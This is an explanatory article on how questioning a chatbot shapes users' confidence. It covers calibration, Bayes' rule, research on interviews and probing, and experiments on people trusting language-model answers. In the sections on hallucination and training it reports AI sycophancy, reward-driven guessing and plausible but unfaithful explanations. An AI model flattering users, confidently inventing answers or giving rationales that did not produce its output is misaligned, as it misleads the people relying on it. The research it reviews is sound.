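# How questioning an AI affects people's confidence in its answers, and how much questioning justifies that confidence

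## What calibrated confidence is and what one question can add to it

People who use an AI chatbot often decide whether to believe an answer by asking the chatbot more questions about it. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce likely text in reply to a prompt, and users can question it about an answer for as long as they like. Whether such a conversation gives them good reason to be more confident involves both psychology (how people come to feel confident) and probability (how strongly a reply counts as evidence). Both require a few definitions, most of which predate chatbots.

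Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how long a landlord may keep a deposit after a lease ends, and the chatbot answers thirty days. The tenant asks which law sets the limit, then whether there are exceptions, then whether the chatbot is sure. The chatbot names a statute, lists two exceptions and confirms its answer, all in clear, orderly prose. The tenant now feels sure and sends the landlord an angry letter on day thirty-one.

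The tenant could be confident that thirty days is correct, that this chatbot is generally reliable on tenancy law, or that a mistake would have come to light during those three questions. One of these beliefs can be justified without the others. Someone who thinks a system is mediocre can still have good reason to trust its answer on a point they looked up themselves, and even a good system may give a wrong answer to someone who rightly trusts it. The last belief is easy to overlook because it concerns the tenant's own ability to spot mistakes, which nothing in the conversation tested.

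### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Confidence is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that a person gives to an answer being right. For AI, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for a reader's estimate of how likely the model's answer is to be correct, based only on its text. The model also computes probabilities, but users do not normally see them. The reader's confidence matters because people act on it. *The Psychology of Confidence*, a Perceptronics report for the US Office of Naval Research from the early 1980s, points out that people may act at once, hedge, look for more information or think again, depending on how confident they are.

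Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy over a set of judgments. If a person is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers they hold with 80% confidence are right. Overconfidence is confidence that is higher than accuracy over such a set. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1982) note in *Calibration of probabilities* that one false proposition alone does not discredit a probability of .7, which allows for being wrong three times in ten. But if a person gives .7 to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 turn out true, they write, something is wrong.

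Discrimination is how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. Someone can be very confident on average yet no more confident about right answers than about wrong ones. In *How to measure metacognition*, a review of ways to measure how well people judge their own performance, Fleming and Lau (2014) warn that researchers often confuse discrimination with average confidence.

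Suppose the tenant asks the chatbot twenty questions over a month, writes down how confident they are in each answer, and later finds out which answers were right.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | +20 points |
| 70% | 5 | 4 | 80% | −10 points |
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | +20 points |
| All (average 77.5%) | 20 | 13 | 65% | +12.5 points |

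The bottom row gives the tenant's overconfidence, 12.5 points. Expected calibration error is a stricter measure. It takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band of confidence, drops the plus or minus sign, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by the number of judgments in it:

expected calibration error = sum over bands of (judgments in band ÷ all judgments) × |confidence − accuracy|

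For the tenant this is (5/20 × 20) + (5/20 × 10) + (10/20 × 20) = 17.5 points. This is larger than the signed figure of 12.5 because the underconfidence at 70% no longer cancels part of the overconfidence elsewhere. As Steyvers and colleagues note, the measure does not show whether a person is overconfident or underconfident, so it should be reported with the signed figure. Twenty judgments are far too few in practice, because with five answers in a band, a single answer changes that band's accuracy by 20 points.

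The tenant's discrimination is weak. Average confidence was 79% on the thirteen right answers and 74% on the seven wrong ones, a difference of five points. Another common measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer was given with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for guesswork, 1 for perfect separation, and about 0.61 for this table.

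Good calibration does not guarantee any discrimination. If the tenant had written 65% beside every answer, the expected calibration error would have been zero, but the tenant would not have known which answers to act on. Conversely, a person who wrote 100% beside every right answer and 90% beside every wrong one would discriminate perfectly but be badly overconfident about the wrong ones.

Measuring calibration and discrimination together in a single number requires a scoring rule, which turns each stated probability into a score once the truth is known. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as strictly proper if people get their best expected score only by stating what they really believe. The Brier score is the squared distance between the probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The logarithmic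 score is the logarithm of the probability given to the truth, so higher is better. Under either rule, a person who believes 70% but writes 90% can expect to lose more on the wrong answers than they gain on the right ones, and their expected Brier score rises from 0.21 to 0.25. The tenant's twenty judgments had an average Brier score of 0.2375, slightly worse than the 0.2275 they would have received for stating 65% every time, because their slight discrimination did not make up for their overconfidence.

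### What one reply is worth

These measures need a record of many judgments. A person in the middle of a conversation has only one answer and one reply to go on, and the rule for how far that reply should move them is Bayes' rule. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong:

odds after the reply = odds before the reply × likelihood ratio

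The likelihood ratio is the probability of the reply if the answer is right divided by its probability if the answer is wrong. A reply that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change a person's confidence in the answer, however reassuring it sounds.

Suppose the tenant starts out 70% confident, which is odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33. The tenant asks "Are you sure?" and the chatbot replies "yes". Suppose it does so 95% of the time when its answer is right and 85% of the time when its answer is wrong. (These rates are made up for illustration; the real rates for a given chatbot have to be measured.) The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.12. The new odds are 2.33 × 1.12, or about 2.6, so the reply justifies raising the tenant's confidence by two points, to 72%.

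Counting cases gives the same result. Of 1,000 such answers, 700 are right and 300 wrong. The chatbot stands by 665 of the right ones and 255 of the wrong ones, so 665 of the 920 answers it stands by are right.

Suppose that the tenant instead reads the relevant clause in the statute, and that right answers pass this check 95% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time. These figures are also invented. Wrong answers may pass because the tenant misreads the clause or finds an outdated version.

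| Check | Passes if right | Passes if wrong | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking "Are you sure?" | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 72% | 44% |
| Looking up the source | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 92% | 13% |

Right answers pass both checks equally often, so the checks differ only in how often wrong answers pass. The tenant's initial 70% comes from a belief about the chatbot's general reliability. The belief that a mistake would have come to light concerns how often wrong answers pass, and a tenant who has never considered that rate can't know how much a "yes" should raise their confidence. A tenant who goes from 70% to 90% after a "yes" is giving it a likelihood ratio of nearly 4, which would be correct only if the chatbot stood by about a quarter of its wrong answers instead of 85% of them. The tenant also can't multiply by the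 same ratio for each further question, because replies from one system tend to share its mistakes.

As the last column of the table shows, a "no" to "Are you sure?" should lower the tenant's confidence from 70% to 44%, while a "yes" should raise it by only two points. A "no" has the larger effect because it is rare and comes more often with wrong answers. Before asking, the tenant should expect a "yes" 92% of the time and a "no" 8% of the time, and the average of the two resulting confidences, weighted by those chances, is 70% again. For any question, the average confidence a person expects to have after the reply should equal their confidence before asking. If they would become more confident whatever the chatbot replied, they have misjudged how much at least one of the possible replies should change their confidence.

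### Why a wrong answer can come with a good defence

There are several reasons not to count on a language model that has the law wrong to hesitate, or to struggle when asked for the exceptions. A human expert might do either, so the 85% in the example may look unfair.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace plausible falsehoods, which the field calls hallucinations, to ordinary statistics. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they argue, we should expect a model fresh from that training to invent at least a fifth of birthdays. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing improves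 a model's score. When they asked a 2025 model for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Each had the form of a correct answer, so a user who saw only one would have had no reason to suspect it.

A request to justify the answer is another prompt to the model, and because the conversation now contains the wrong answer, text supporting that answer is a likely continuation. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) distinguishes a plausible rationale, which convinces a reader, from a faithful one, which reports what actually produced the output. So the statute and the two exceptions may have had no part in producing "thirty days". Experiments on small models suggest how this can happen. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) could often predict a model's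 final answer from its internal state before it had written any reasoning. When they artificially pushed that state towards the wrong answer, the model sometimes produced a false premise to fit, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. An artificial push is not an ordinary error, and the models were far smaller than commercial ones, so the experiments show that reasoning can follow an answer already settled but give little evidence of how often it does.

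Developers also commonly train a model to produce the kinds of responses that people rate highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) observe in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this method trains a model to sound truthful without necessarily making it truthful. Raters also prefer responses that agree with them, a preference that *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists as a source of hallucination. The AI's resulting tendency to agree with what the user believes or seems to want is called sycophancy.

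Sycophancy weakens a model's reply as evidence by moving the likelihood ratio towards one. If the tenant asks "So it's thirty days, then?", a sycophantic model will tend to agree whether or not thirty days is right, so it agrees at more similar rates in the two cases. If the tenant sounds doubtful, the same model may back down from a right answer about as readily as from a wrong one, which makes backing down no better as evidence than agreeing. In both cases the reply mainly reflects how the tenant phrased the question.

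An independent check avoids this because its result does not depend on the system that gave the answer. A tenant can open the statute or call a tenants' advice line, but asking the chatbot for the statute's name is not an independent check until someone opens the statute. Some checks are only partly independent. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, people judged claims about a story they could not read, and the experts who made the claims could support them with quotations that the software certified as word for word. The experts could not alter the wording of a certified quotation, but they chose which passages to quote, and an accurate quotation can mislead if the next paragraph contradicts it. A tenant who reads only the clause the chatbot quoted is in a similar position, and would do better to read the rest of the section as well.

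## Interviews with people: confidence that grows without accuracy

Psychologists were measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy decades before people could question chatbots. Participants in their experiments read about other people or interviewed them, then predicted something about them or judged whether they were lying. In several of these experiments, extra information made participants more confident, or made them feel they had learned something useful, without making their judgments more accurate.

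### One case in four instalments

In *Overconfidence in case-study judgments* (1965), the psychologist Stuart Oskamp observed that clinical psychologists usually become much more confident between first approaching a case and writing their report, and he tested whether their conclusions also become more accurate. His 32 judges were eight clinical psychologists, 18 graduate students and six undergraduates. They all read about the same man in four stages. After each stage, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his behaviour and attitudes and stated their confidence in each answer. Each question had five options, so guessing would give 20% accuracy.

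| Stage | New material | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Answers changed (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few basic facts | 26.0% | 33.2% | 7.2 points | – |
| 2 | Childhood | 23.0% | 39.2% | 16.2 points | 13.2 |
| 3 | School and college | 28.4% | 46.0% | 17.6 points | 11.4 |
| 4 | Army service and later life | 27.8% | 52.8% | 25.0 points | 8.1 |

The judges' confidence rose by almost 20 points, but their accuracy rose by less than two. They were taking the new material into account, since they changed about half their answers after the second stage.

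The study used a single case, and perhaps its 25 questions couldn't be answered from any life history. If so, the study doesn't show that information is useless in general, but the judges' confidence still shouldn't have risen much. Answering the same questions four times may also have made the answers feel familiar, regardless of what the new pages contained.

### Interviews with random answers

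Unlike Oskamp's judges, an interviewer can ask questions, and might be expected to do better by pursuing whatever seems important. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, tested interviews in which interviewers choose their own questions. Each of 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed a fellow student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's grade point average (GPA) for one semester. Before predicting, they learned the student's earlier GPA and were told it was the best statistical predictor available. Most of them also predicted the GPA of a second student they had not interviewed, using only background facts and earlier grades.

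Twenty-six of the interviewers could ask only yes-or-no or this-or-that questions, and in the second half of the interview, the interviewee secretly chose each answer by looking at the first letters of the question's last two words. If both letters came from the same half of the alphabet, the answer was yes (or the first option). Otherwise it was no (or the second). "Do you study on weekends?" would get a yes, and "Do you study every night?" a no. An interviewer could easily make sense of those answers by imagining a student who relaxes during the week and catches up on Saturday. But a student with any other habits would have given the same answers, so their likelihood ratio was 1.

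No interviewer reported noticing that the answers were random. Interviewers rated on a four-point scale whether the interview had given them valuable information. Those who got random answers averaged 3.31, compared with 3.00 for those who got truthful answers to the same kinds of question and 3.12 for those who could ask anything. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The interviews also made predictions worse. The table shows how closely each set of predictions followed the actual grades, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

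| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with actual grades |
|---|---|
| Earlier GPA alone, with no human judgment | .65 |
| Judgment from earlier GPA and background facts | .61 |
| Judgment from the same information plus an interview | .31 |

Dana and colleagues attribute the drop to dilution, in which irrelevant details make people rely less on good information, here the earlier grades. They attribute the interviewers' satisfaction to sensemaking, the ability to fit almost any set of answers into a coherent story. In one of their examples, a woman with the wrong start time arrived 25 minutes late for a panel interview, thinking she was early. She got the job, and an interviewer later praised her for being so composed despite being late, but the panel had asked nothing that would have tested this impression. Interviewers also tend to ask questions that fit what they already believe.

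The evidence that interviews reduce accuracy is weaker than the evidence that people can't tell good interviews from bad ones. The first study used only five interviewees, who supplied seven semester grades in total. In a second study, 64 students watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them, and their predictions were about equally poor with an interview (.28) and without one (.26). Earlier grades were a weaker predictor for these interviewees (.37), so there was less good information to dilute. When the researchers pooled the two studies, interviews still reduced accuracy.

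After making their predictions, the viewers learned that half the recordings contained random answers, and guessed which kind they had seen. They recognised 29 of the 32 truthful interviews but also judged 19 of the 32 random ones to be truthful. So only 60% of the 48 recordings they judged truthful actually were, compared with the 50% they could expect without watching. In a third study, 169 students ranked the types of interview by how much each would help them predict grades, and 57% preferred a random interview to none.

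Dana and colleagues recount a case from outside the laboratory that points the same way. In 1979 a new law forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more students late in the admissions season. The school had already rejected these applicants, largely because of unstructured interviews. By the end of their training and a year of practice, they had done about as well as the students the school had chosen first.

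### The probing effect

Grades are hard to predict from conversation, so perhaps these interviewers could learn little that would help. Follow-up questions ought to be more useful when the other person may be lying, because a liar has to invent more details and may slip up. Deception researchers call follow-up questions probes, whether they ask for more information or openly challenge the speaker.

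Buller, Comstock and colleagues (1989), in *The Effect of Probing on Deceivers and Truthtellers*, had students interview other students about their answers to a personality questionnaire. In about half of the 148 interviews, the speaker had been told to lie. After a minute, half of the interviewers began asking for the reasons behind each answer, while the rest kept collecting one-word answers. Those who probed rated the speakers' honesty at 11.25 on average, compared with 10.19 for those who did not. Probing raised the ratings of liars and truth-tellers alike, so the interviewers were no better at telling them apart.

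Levine and McCornack (2001), in *Behavioral Adaptation, Confidence, and Heuristic-Based Explanations of the Probing Effect*, tested three explanations of this result, which deception researchers call the probing effect. The most popular was behavioural adaptation, the idea that speakers sense suspicion and adjust their behaviour to look honest. Buller and colleagues had found some support for it, since liars made more eye contact once probing began. But Levine and McCornack reviewed the earlier studies and found that six of the nine behaviours that changed under probing had changed in the direction people associate with lying, such as more pauses and more speech errors. Defenders of behavioural adaptation had answered earlier criticism of this kind in *Behavioral adaptation in deceptive transactions fact or fiction* (1996).

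Levine and McCornack then ran an experiment in which the speakers could not adapt. They filmed students giving true and false answers about their attitudes, then explaining those answers after a neutral request to say more. They edited the recordings so that the interviewer's request sounded friendly in one version and openly disbelieving in another. In a further version, they cut the request and joined the explanation directly to the answer. The 337 viewers rated speakers as more honest when they heard a request, although the speakers' words and gestures were the same in every version. This design also removes a weakness of the 1989 study, in which speakers who faced no probes said little beyond "true" or "false", so the probed speakers also talked much more. The editing was not quite seamless, as test viewers found the disbelieving version slightly less natural than the others.

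A second explanation was that questioning makes listeners more confident that they can spot a lie, and so readier to believe what they hear. The data did not fit that either. The third was that listeners use a mental shortcut, or heuristic, roughly that someone who has been questioned and not caught lying is probably honest. Levine and McCornack tested this in two further experiments. The first, with 136 people, gave ambiguous results, and the second, with 143, supported it. The evidence for the effect is therefore better than the evidence for this explanation. The shortcut resembles the tenant's belief that three questions would have exposed a mistake.

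Bond, Malloy and colleagues looked for the reverse effect in prison inmates. They expected inmates, who tend to suspect lies, to trust speakers less after questioning them. But inmates who relied on the shortcut trusted speakers more, like everyone else.

Levine calls the effect "quite robust" on his website, but it has not appeared on every measure. At the end of the 1989 study, the experimenters told the interviewers that some speakers might have lied and asked for a simple verdict on each. Probing made no detectable difference to those verdicts. The effect may therefore depend partly on listeners having no particular reason to expect a lie. The first experiment on probing, by Stiff and Miller in 1986, had no group without probes, so its small effect shows only that speakers seemed slightly more honest after suspicious questions than after friendly ones.

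### How strong the evidence looks

Griffin and Tversky claim in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992) that people pay too much attention to the strength of evidence and too little to its weight, which may explain why a full life history or a smooth interview raises confidence so easily. Strength is how extreme the evidence is, and weight is how reliable it is or how much of it there is. In a letter of recommendation, the strength is how warmly the writer praises the candidate, and the weight is how credible the writer is.

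For example, suppose a coin is biased to land on one side 60% of the time, and that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails.

| Result | Share of heads | Surplus of heads | Probability that the coin favours heads |
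|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads, 0 tails | 100% | 3 | 77% |
| 10 heads, 7 tails | 59% | 3 | 77% |
| 19 heads, 14 tails | 58% | 5 | 88% |

Three heads in a row are weaker evidence than 19 heads in 33 tosses, but they look more convincing. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990) summarises experiments with problems like this, in which people were overconfident when a small sample gave an extreme result and underconfident when a large sample gave a moderate one. The theory therefore predicts overconfidence only in some cases, and it can explain why some earlier researchers found people too cautious.

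Another of these experiments is closer to an interview. People met a stranger briefly and then predicted how that person would behave in a series of prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player chooses whether to cooperate or to gain at the other's expense. They were clearly overconfident in these predictions and slightly underconfident in predictions of their own choices. A short meeting can leave a vivid impression, but it is a small sample of how someone behaves. The same may have been true of Oskamp's case history, though his experiment did not separate strength from weight.

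### Counting one source several times

The weight of evidence is also easy to overestimate when several pieces of it come from the same source. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, isolated this error with a guessing game. Participants estimated the number of items in an imaginary container from the reports of equally accurate computers. In one round, four computers estimated 12, 9, 10 and 0. One group of participants saw these numbers, and the best estimate from them is the average, 7.75.

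The other group saw the first computer's estimate of 12, then three more numbers, 10.5, 11 and 6, each the average of 12 and one of the other computers' estimates. They knew how these numbers were calculated, so they could work backwards to the original four estimates and also reach 7.75. Simply averaging the four numbers on the screen gives 9.88 instead, because it gives the first computer's estimate five-eighths of the weight instead of a quarter. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

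The true number in that round was 10, so the mistake happened to help. Over many rounds such errors average out, but they make each estimate depend too heavily on one source. In another round, the true number was 10,000 and the first computer's estimate was far too low. The median answer was 7,232 among people who saw the original estimates and 6,200 among those who saw the averages. The two groups differed in the predicted direction in nine of the ten rounds, and the error cost participants almost half of what they would typically earn for accuracy.

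Most people either corrected for the repetition almost fully or hardly at all. On a scale where 0 means full correction and 1 means none, the median participant in Enke and Zimmermann's study scored 0.68. Tripling the payments made people take longer, but the median was still 0.65. When the task had only two computers and one averaged report, the median fell to 0.00. Most people also corrected properly when they saw both versions of the task, which drew their attention to the difference. So people could do the arithmetic but often did not notice that they needed to.

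These participants estimated quantities and did not state their confidence, but the same mistake can inflate confidence. Suppose someone gives an answer even odds of being right, then hears three supporting statements, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the statements are independent, the odds become 64 to 1, which justifies 98% confidence, but if the second and third repeat the first, the odds are only 4 to 1, which justifies 80%. In a conversation, no diagram shows which statements share a source, so repetition is probably harder to notice than it was in the laboratory.

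### Questioning that works

Interviews can still be informative, especially when they are structured, meaning that every candidate answers the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers against a scale set in advance. McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues (1994) pooled the research on employment interviews and found a correlation with later job performance of .44 for structured interviews and .33 for unstructured ones, after statistical corrections. Fixed questions stop an interviewer from asking until the story feels complete, and they make candidates' answers comparable. But the gain is modest, and it compares one kind of interview with another. As Dana and colleagues point out, an interview's own correlation with performance doesn't show that it adds anything to what the employer already knew. The correlation of .31 that their students achieved with interviews might seem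 respectable on its own, but the same students achieved .61 without them.

Strategic questioning has produced a larger gain in lie detection. Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2006) gave police trainees some evidence against suspects who had either committed a mock theft or were innocent, then had the trainees interview them. Half the trainees had learned to ask questions related to the evidence before revealing it. For example, if the evidence is a fingerprint on a bag, the interviewer first asks whether the suspect went near the bag, and only then mentions the fingerprint. A guilty suspect will often deny having been near it, while an innocent one has little reason to. The trained interviewers judged 85.4% of suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for the untrained. If both kinds of error were equally common, the likelihood ratio of a verdict was about 5.8 for trained interviewers and 1.3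 for untrained ones.

The trained interviewers could compare the suspect's answers with a fact that the suspect did not control and did not know the interviewers had. The students in the 1989 study questioned strangers about their personalities and had nothing to compare the answers with. Buller and colleagues suggested that probing might work better for people who know the speaker well enough to check the replies, but warned that people very close to a speaker also tend to assume they are hearing the truth.

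## How sure people are before they ask anything

By the time people question a chatbot's answer, they have read it and formed some confidence in it. Under Bayes' rule, a mistake in this starting confidence carries through every later question. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's answers on tenancy law are right, but a tenant feels 90% sure after reading one. The tenant then checks the answer against the statute, a test that a right answer is 4.75 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. If the answer passes, the tenant should be 88% confident but will be 98% confident, even if the only mistake was in the starting confidence.

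### Judging an answer from its text

Steyvers and colleagues measured this starting confidence in 301 people, each of whom judged 40 answers from a language model. Participants saw each question with the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. They could not ask the model anything. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. These models, from 2022 to 2024, are now several generations old.

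The researchers compared readers' confidence with the models' own. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model assigned to each of the four letters. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true".

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
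|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but readers did only slightly better than chance (0.5). So the models had information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

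Readers were also worse calibrated than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they were overconfident. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, their expected calibration error was about 29 points, and it was no lower for people who thought they knew the subject well.

The size of the overconfidence depends partly on how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted a roughly even spread from low to high model confidence, so they included more hard questions than an ordinary sample would. Readers who were used to seeing the same models do better would therefore have looked overconfident. Newer models also make fewer mistakes on such questions, which should reduce overconfidence if readers' confidence stays the same. But neither point explains why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

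After judging the model's answer to each multiple-choice question, participants chose their own. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Most of them knew too little about the subjects to judge the answer by anything except how the explanation read.

### Length and wording

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the model's stated confidence in the answer (sure, somewhat sure or not sure). For each level of confidence, they used explanations of three lengths: a long one (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) and a bare statement of about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

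Readers were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when there was no explanation. But long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word statements.

Wording also had a strong effect. Readers became more confident when they saw "I am sure", even though it was about as likely to accompany a wrong answer as a right one. Each question appeared about equally often with each wording, so the phrase had a likelihood ratio close to 1. The readers' response was not unreasonable, since they could not know that the wording was arbitrary, and people who say they are unsure usually have a reason.

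The researchers then looked only at the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, for example where a reader had seen "I am not sure" on an answer to which the model gave a low probability. In these ratings, readers were much better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, for all three models. So readers can make good use of hedging when it reflects the model's confidence.

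But no participant used a model that hedged in this way. People who used one every day might learn to rely on the hedges, or might stop noticing them. The matched wording also didn't lead participants to choose more right answers themselves. They could use it to decide which answers to doubt, but they would have had to find the right ones elsewhere.

### When the answer is almost always wrong

Steyvers and colleagues asked people to judge a model's answer. In ordinary use, people have a question of their own, and they can also decide that they don't know the answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied that decision in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, using five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone was asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*,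 and could always decline to answer.

In most of the experiments, participants with access to AI could press a button to see a brief reply from Step 3.5 Flash, a model from the Chinese company StepFun. They could not ask it anything further. The researchers asked about details that people rarely write about online, so that the model would invent an answer. After the first experiment, they stopped using the live model, which had sometimes failed to respond, and showed one of three stored replies to each question.

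In some groups in the later experiments, participants gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. Each cell in the table gives the figure without AI, then the figure with it.

| Experiment | Declined to answer | Answered correctly | Average confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% → 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% → 3% | – | – |
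| 2, no money at stake | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% | 29.6 → 75.9 |
| 2, money at stake | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% | 37.7 → 73.5 |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% | – |
| 3, money at stake | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% | – |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% | – |
| 4, money at stake | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% | – |

In Experiment 4, the AI's reply appeared automatically beside every question, and people declined about as rarely as they did when they had to ask for it. So choosing to consult the AI does not explain the effect.

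Only Experiment 2 measured confidence. Without AI or money, average confidence was within about two points of accuracy. With AI, it was 66 points above it. These gaps are approximate because participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 rather than stating a probability, and because declining to answer counted as not being correct.

According to the paper's abstract, people with AI were correct about a third as often and their confidence "nearly doubled", but the paper's tables show that these two figures come from different conditions. With no money at stake, people were correct about a third as often, and their confidence was 2.6 times as high. With money at stake, they were correct about half as often, and their confidence nearly doubled.

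People followed the AI's stored replies closely. Two of the 18 replies would count as correct under the researchers' answer key, so someone who copied every reply could expect to get about 11% right. One of the two gave a cartoon turtle's colour as green, and the other described the football team's shirts as white, though with blue trim instead of red. With no money at stake, participants who could ask the AI for advice got 10% right in Experiment 2 and 11% in Experiment 3, and they asked for it on more than five of the six questions. People without AI got 28% right, so some of those with AI must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

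Money made people more careful. They asked for advice on 4.9 questions instead of 5.4 in Experiment 2, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Experiment 3. They also gave more correct answers. In Experiments 3 and 4, which reminded them of the payments at every question, they declined slightly more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would make people decline more often and that AI would weaken this effect, but they found no sign of weakening in any of the three experiments.

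Under these payments, answering gains money on average only if a person is more than 50% likely to be right. People with AI were about 74% confident on average, so they would expect to gain money by answering. But at the rates in the table, someone with AI would lose about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about seven cents for someone without it.

### What wrong-by-design questions can show

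Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible reliance on a good tool can't explain these results, because the AI was almost always wrong. But the participants had no obvious way to know that. Someone who knows from experience that an AI is right about three-quarters of the time on film questions, and so has 75% confidence in each of its answers, is perfectly calibrated over all film questions. If a researcher picks six questions on which the AI fails, that person will appear overconfident by more than 60 points.

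The experiments therefore don't show how overconfident people are in ordinary use, where most answers may be right. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues also asked three newer models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) the six questions. All three failed on the hardest one, about which vehicle a character drives, but they often answered the others correctly. People who relied on these models would have done much better.

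The results are more informative about how well people told right answers from wrong ones. A fluent wrong answer gave people little reason to hesitate and could displace a correct hunch. The effect of money suggests that people had some ability to doubt the AI but did not use it when nothing was at stake. The researchers did not record whether those who overruled the AI had looked anything up. The sums were small and the questions were all of one kind, so larger stakes or more familiar subjects might give different results.

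An experiment can avoid some of this difficulty by including both right and wrong advice. Marcoccia and colleagues describe one in which Shaw and Nave (2026) secretly varied how accurate an AI was. People who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and this continued after the AI had made errors. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", and neither payment nor time pressure removed it. They did not measure whether people declined to answer, which Marcoccia and colleagues set out to do.

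### Guessing one's own score

The film questions were designed to make AI harmful, but the AI helped in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024). Its 246 participants answered 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test, with ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) beside each one. They had to send at least one prompt per question and could send more. They got 13.0 questions right on average, compared with 9.5 for a large group that took the same test without AI in an earlier study. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7.

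Before the test, participants expected to get 16.0 of the 20 questions right. Afterwards, they guessed that they had got 16.5. So most of the overestimate was there before they had read any of ChatGPT's answers to the test, and working through the questions did not correct it. Their confidence in individual answers averaged 82% when they were right and 77% when they were wrong. The AUC was 0.62, about the same as the tenant's in the earlier example.

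These participants could question ChatGPT freely, but they seem to have done so only occasionally. They sent 11,944 prompts, or about 2.4 per question, but most largely repeated the question on the screen. After Fernandes and colleagues removed those, 3,074 prompts remained, or about 0.6 per question, including greetings, requests for clarification and questions about how sure the model was. These averages don't show how many questions received only one prompt. But when asked how they had used the chatbot, 59% of participants described relying on it heavily, for example by pasting in the question without inquiring further.

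People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlation was only 0.21, too weak to predict much about any one person, but it doesn't support the idea that knowing how AI works is enough to prevent overconfidence.

It is less clear that ChatGPT caused the overestimate. In a second study, Fernandes and colleagues tested 245 people with ChatGPT and 207 without it, and promised both groups a bonus for guessing their own scores accurately.

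| Group | Guessed score (of 20) | Actual score (of 20) | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 17.1 | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 13.6 | 9.7 | 3.9 |

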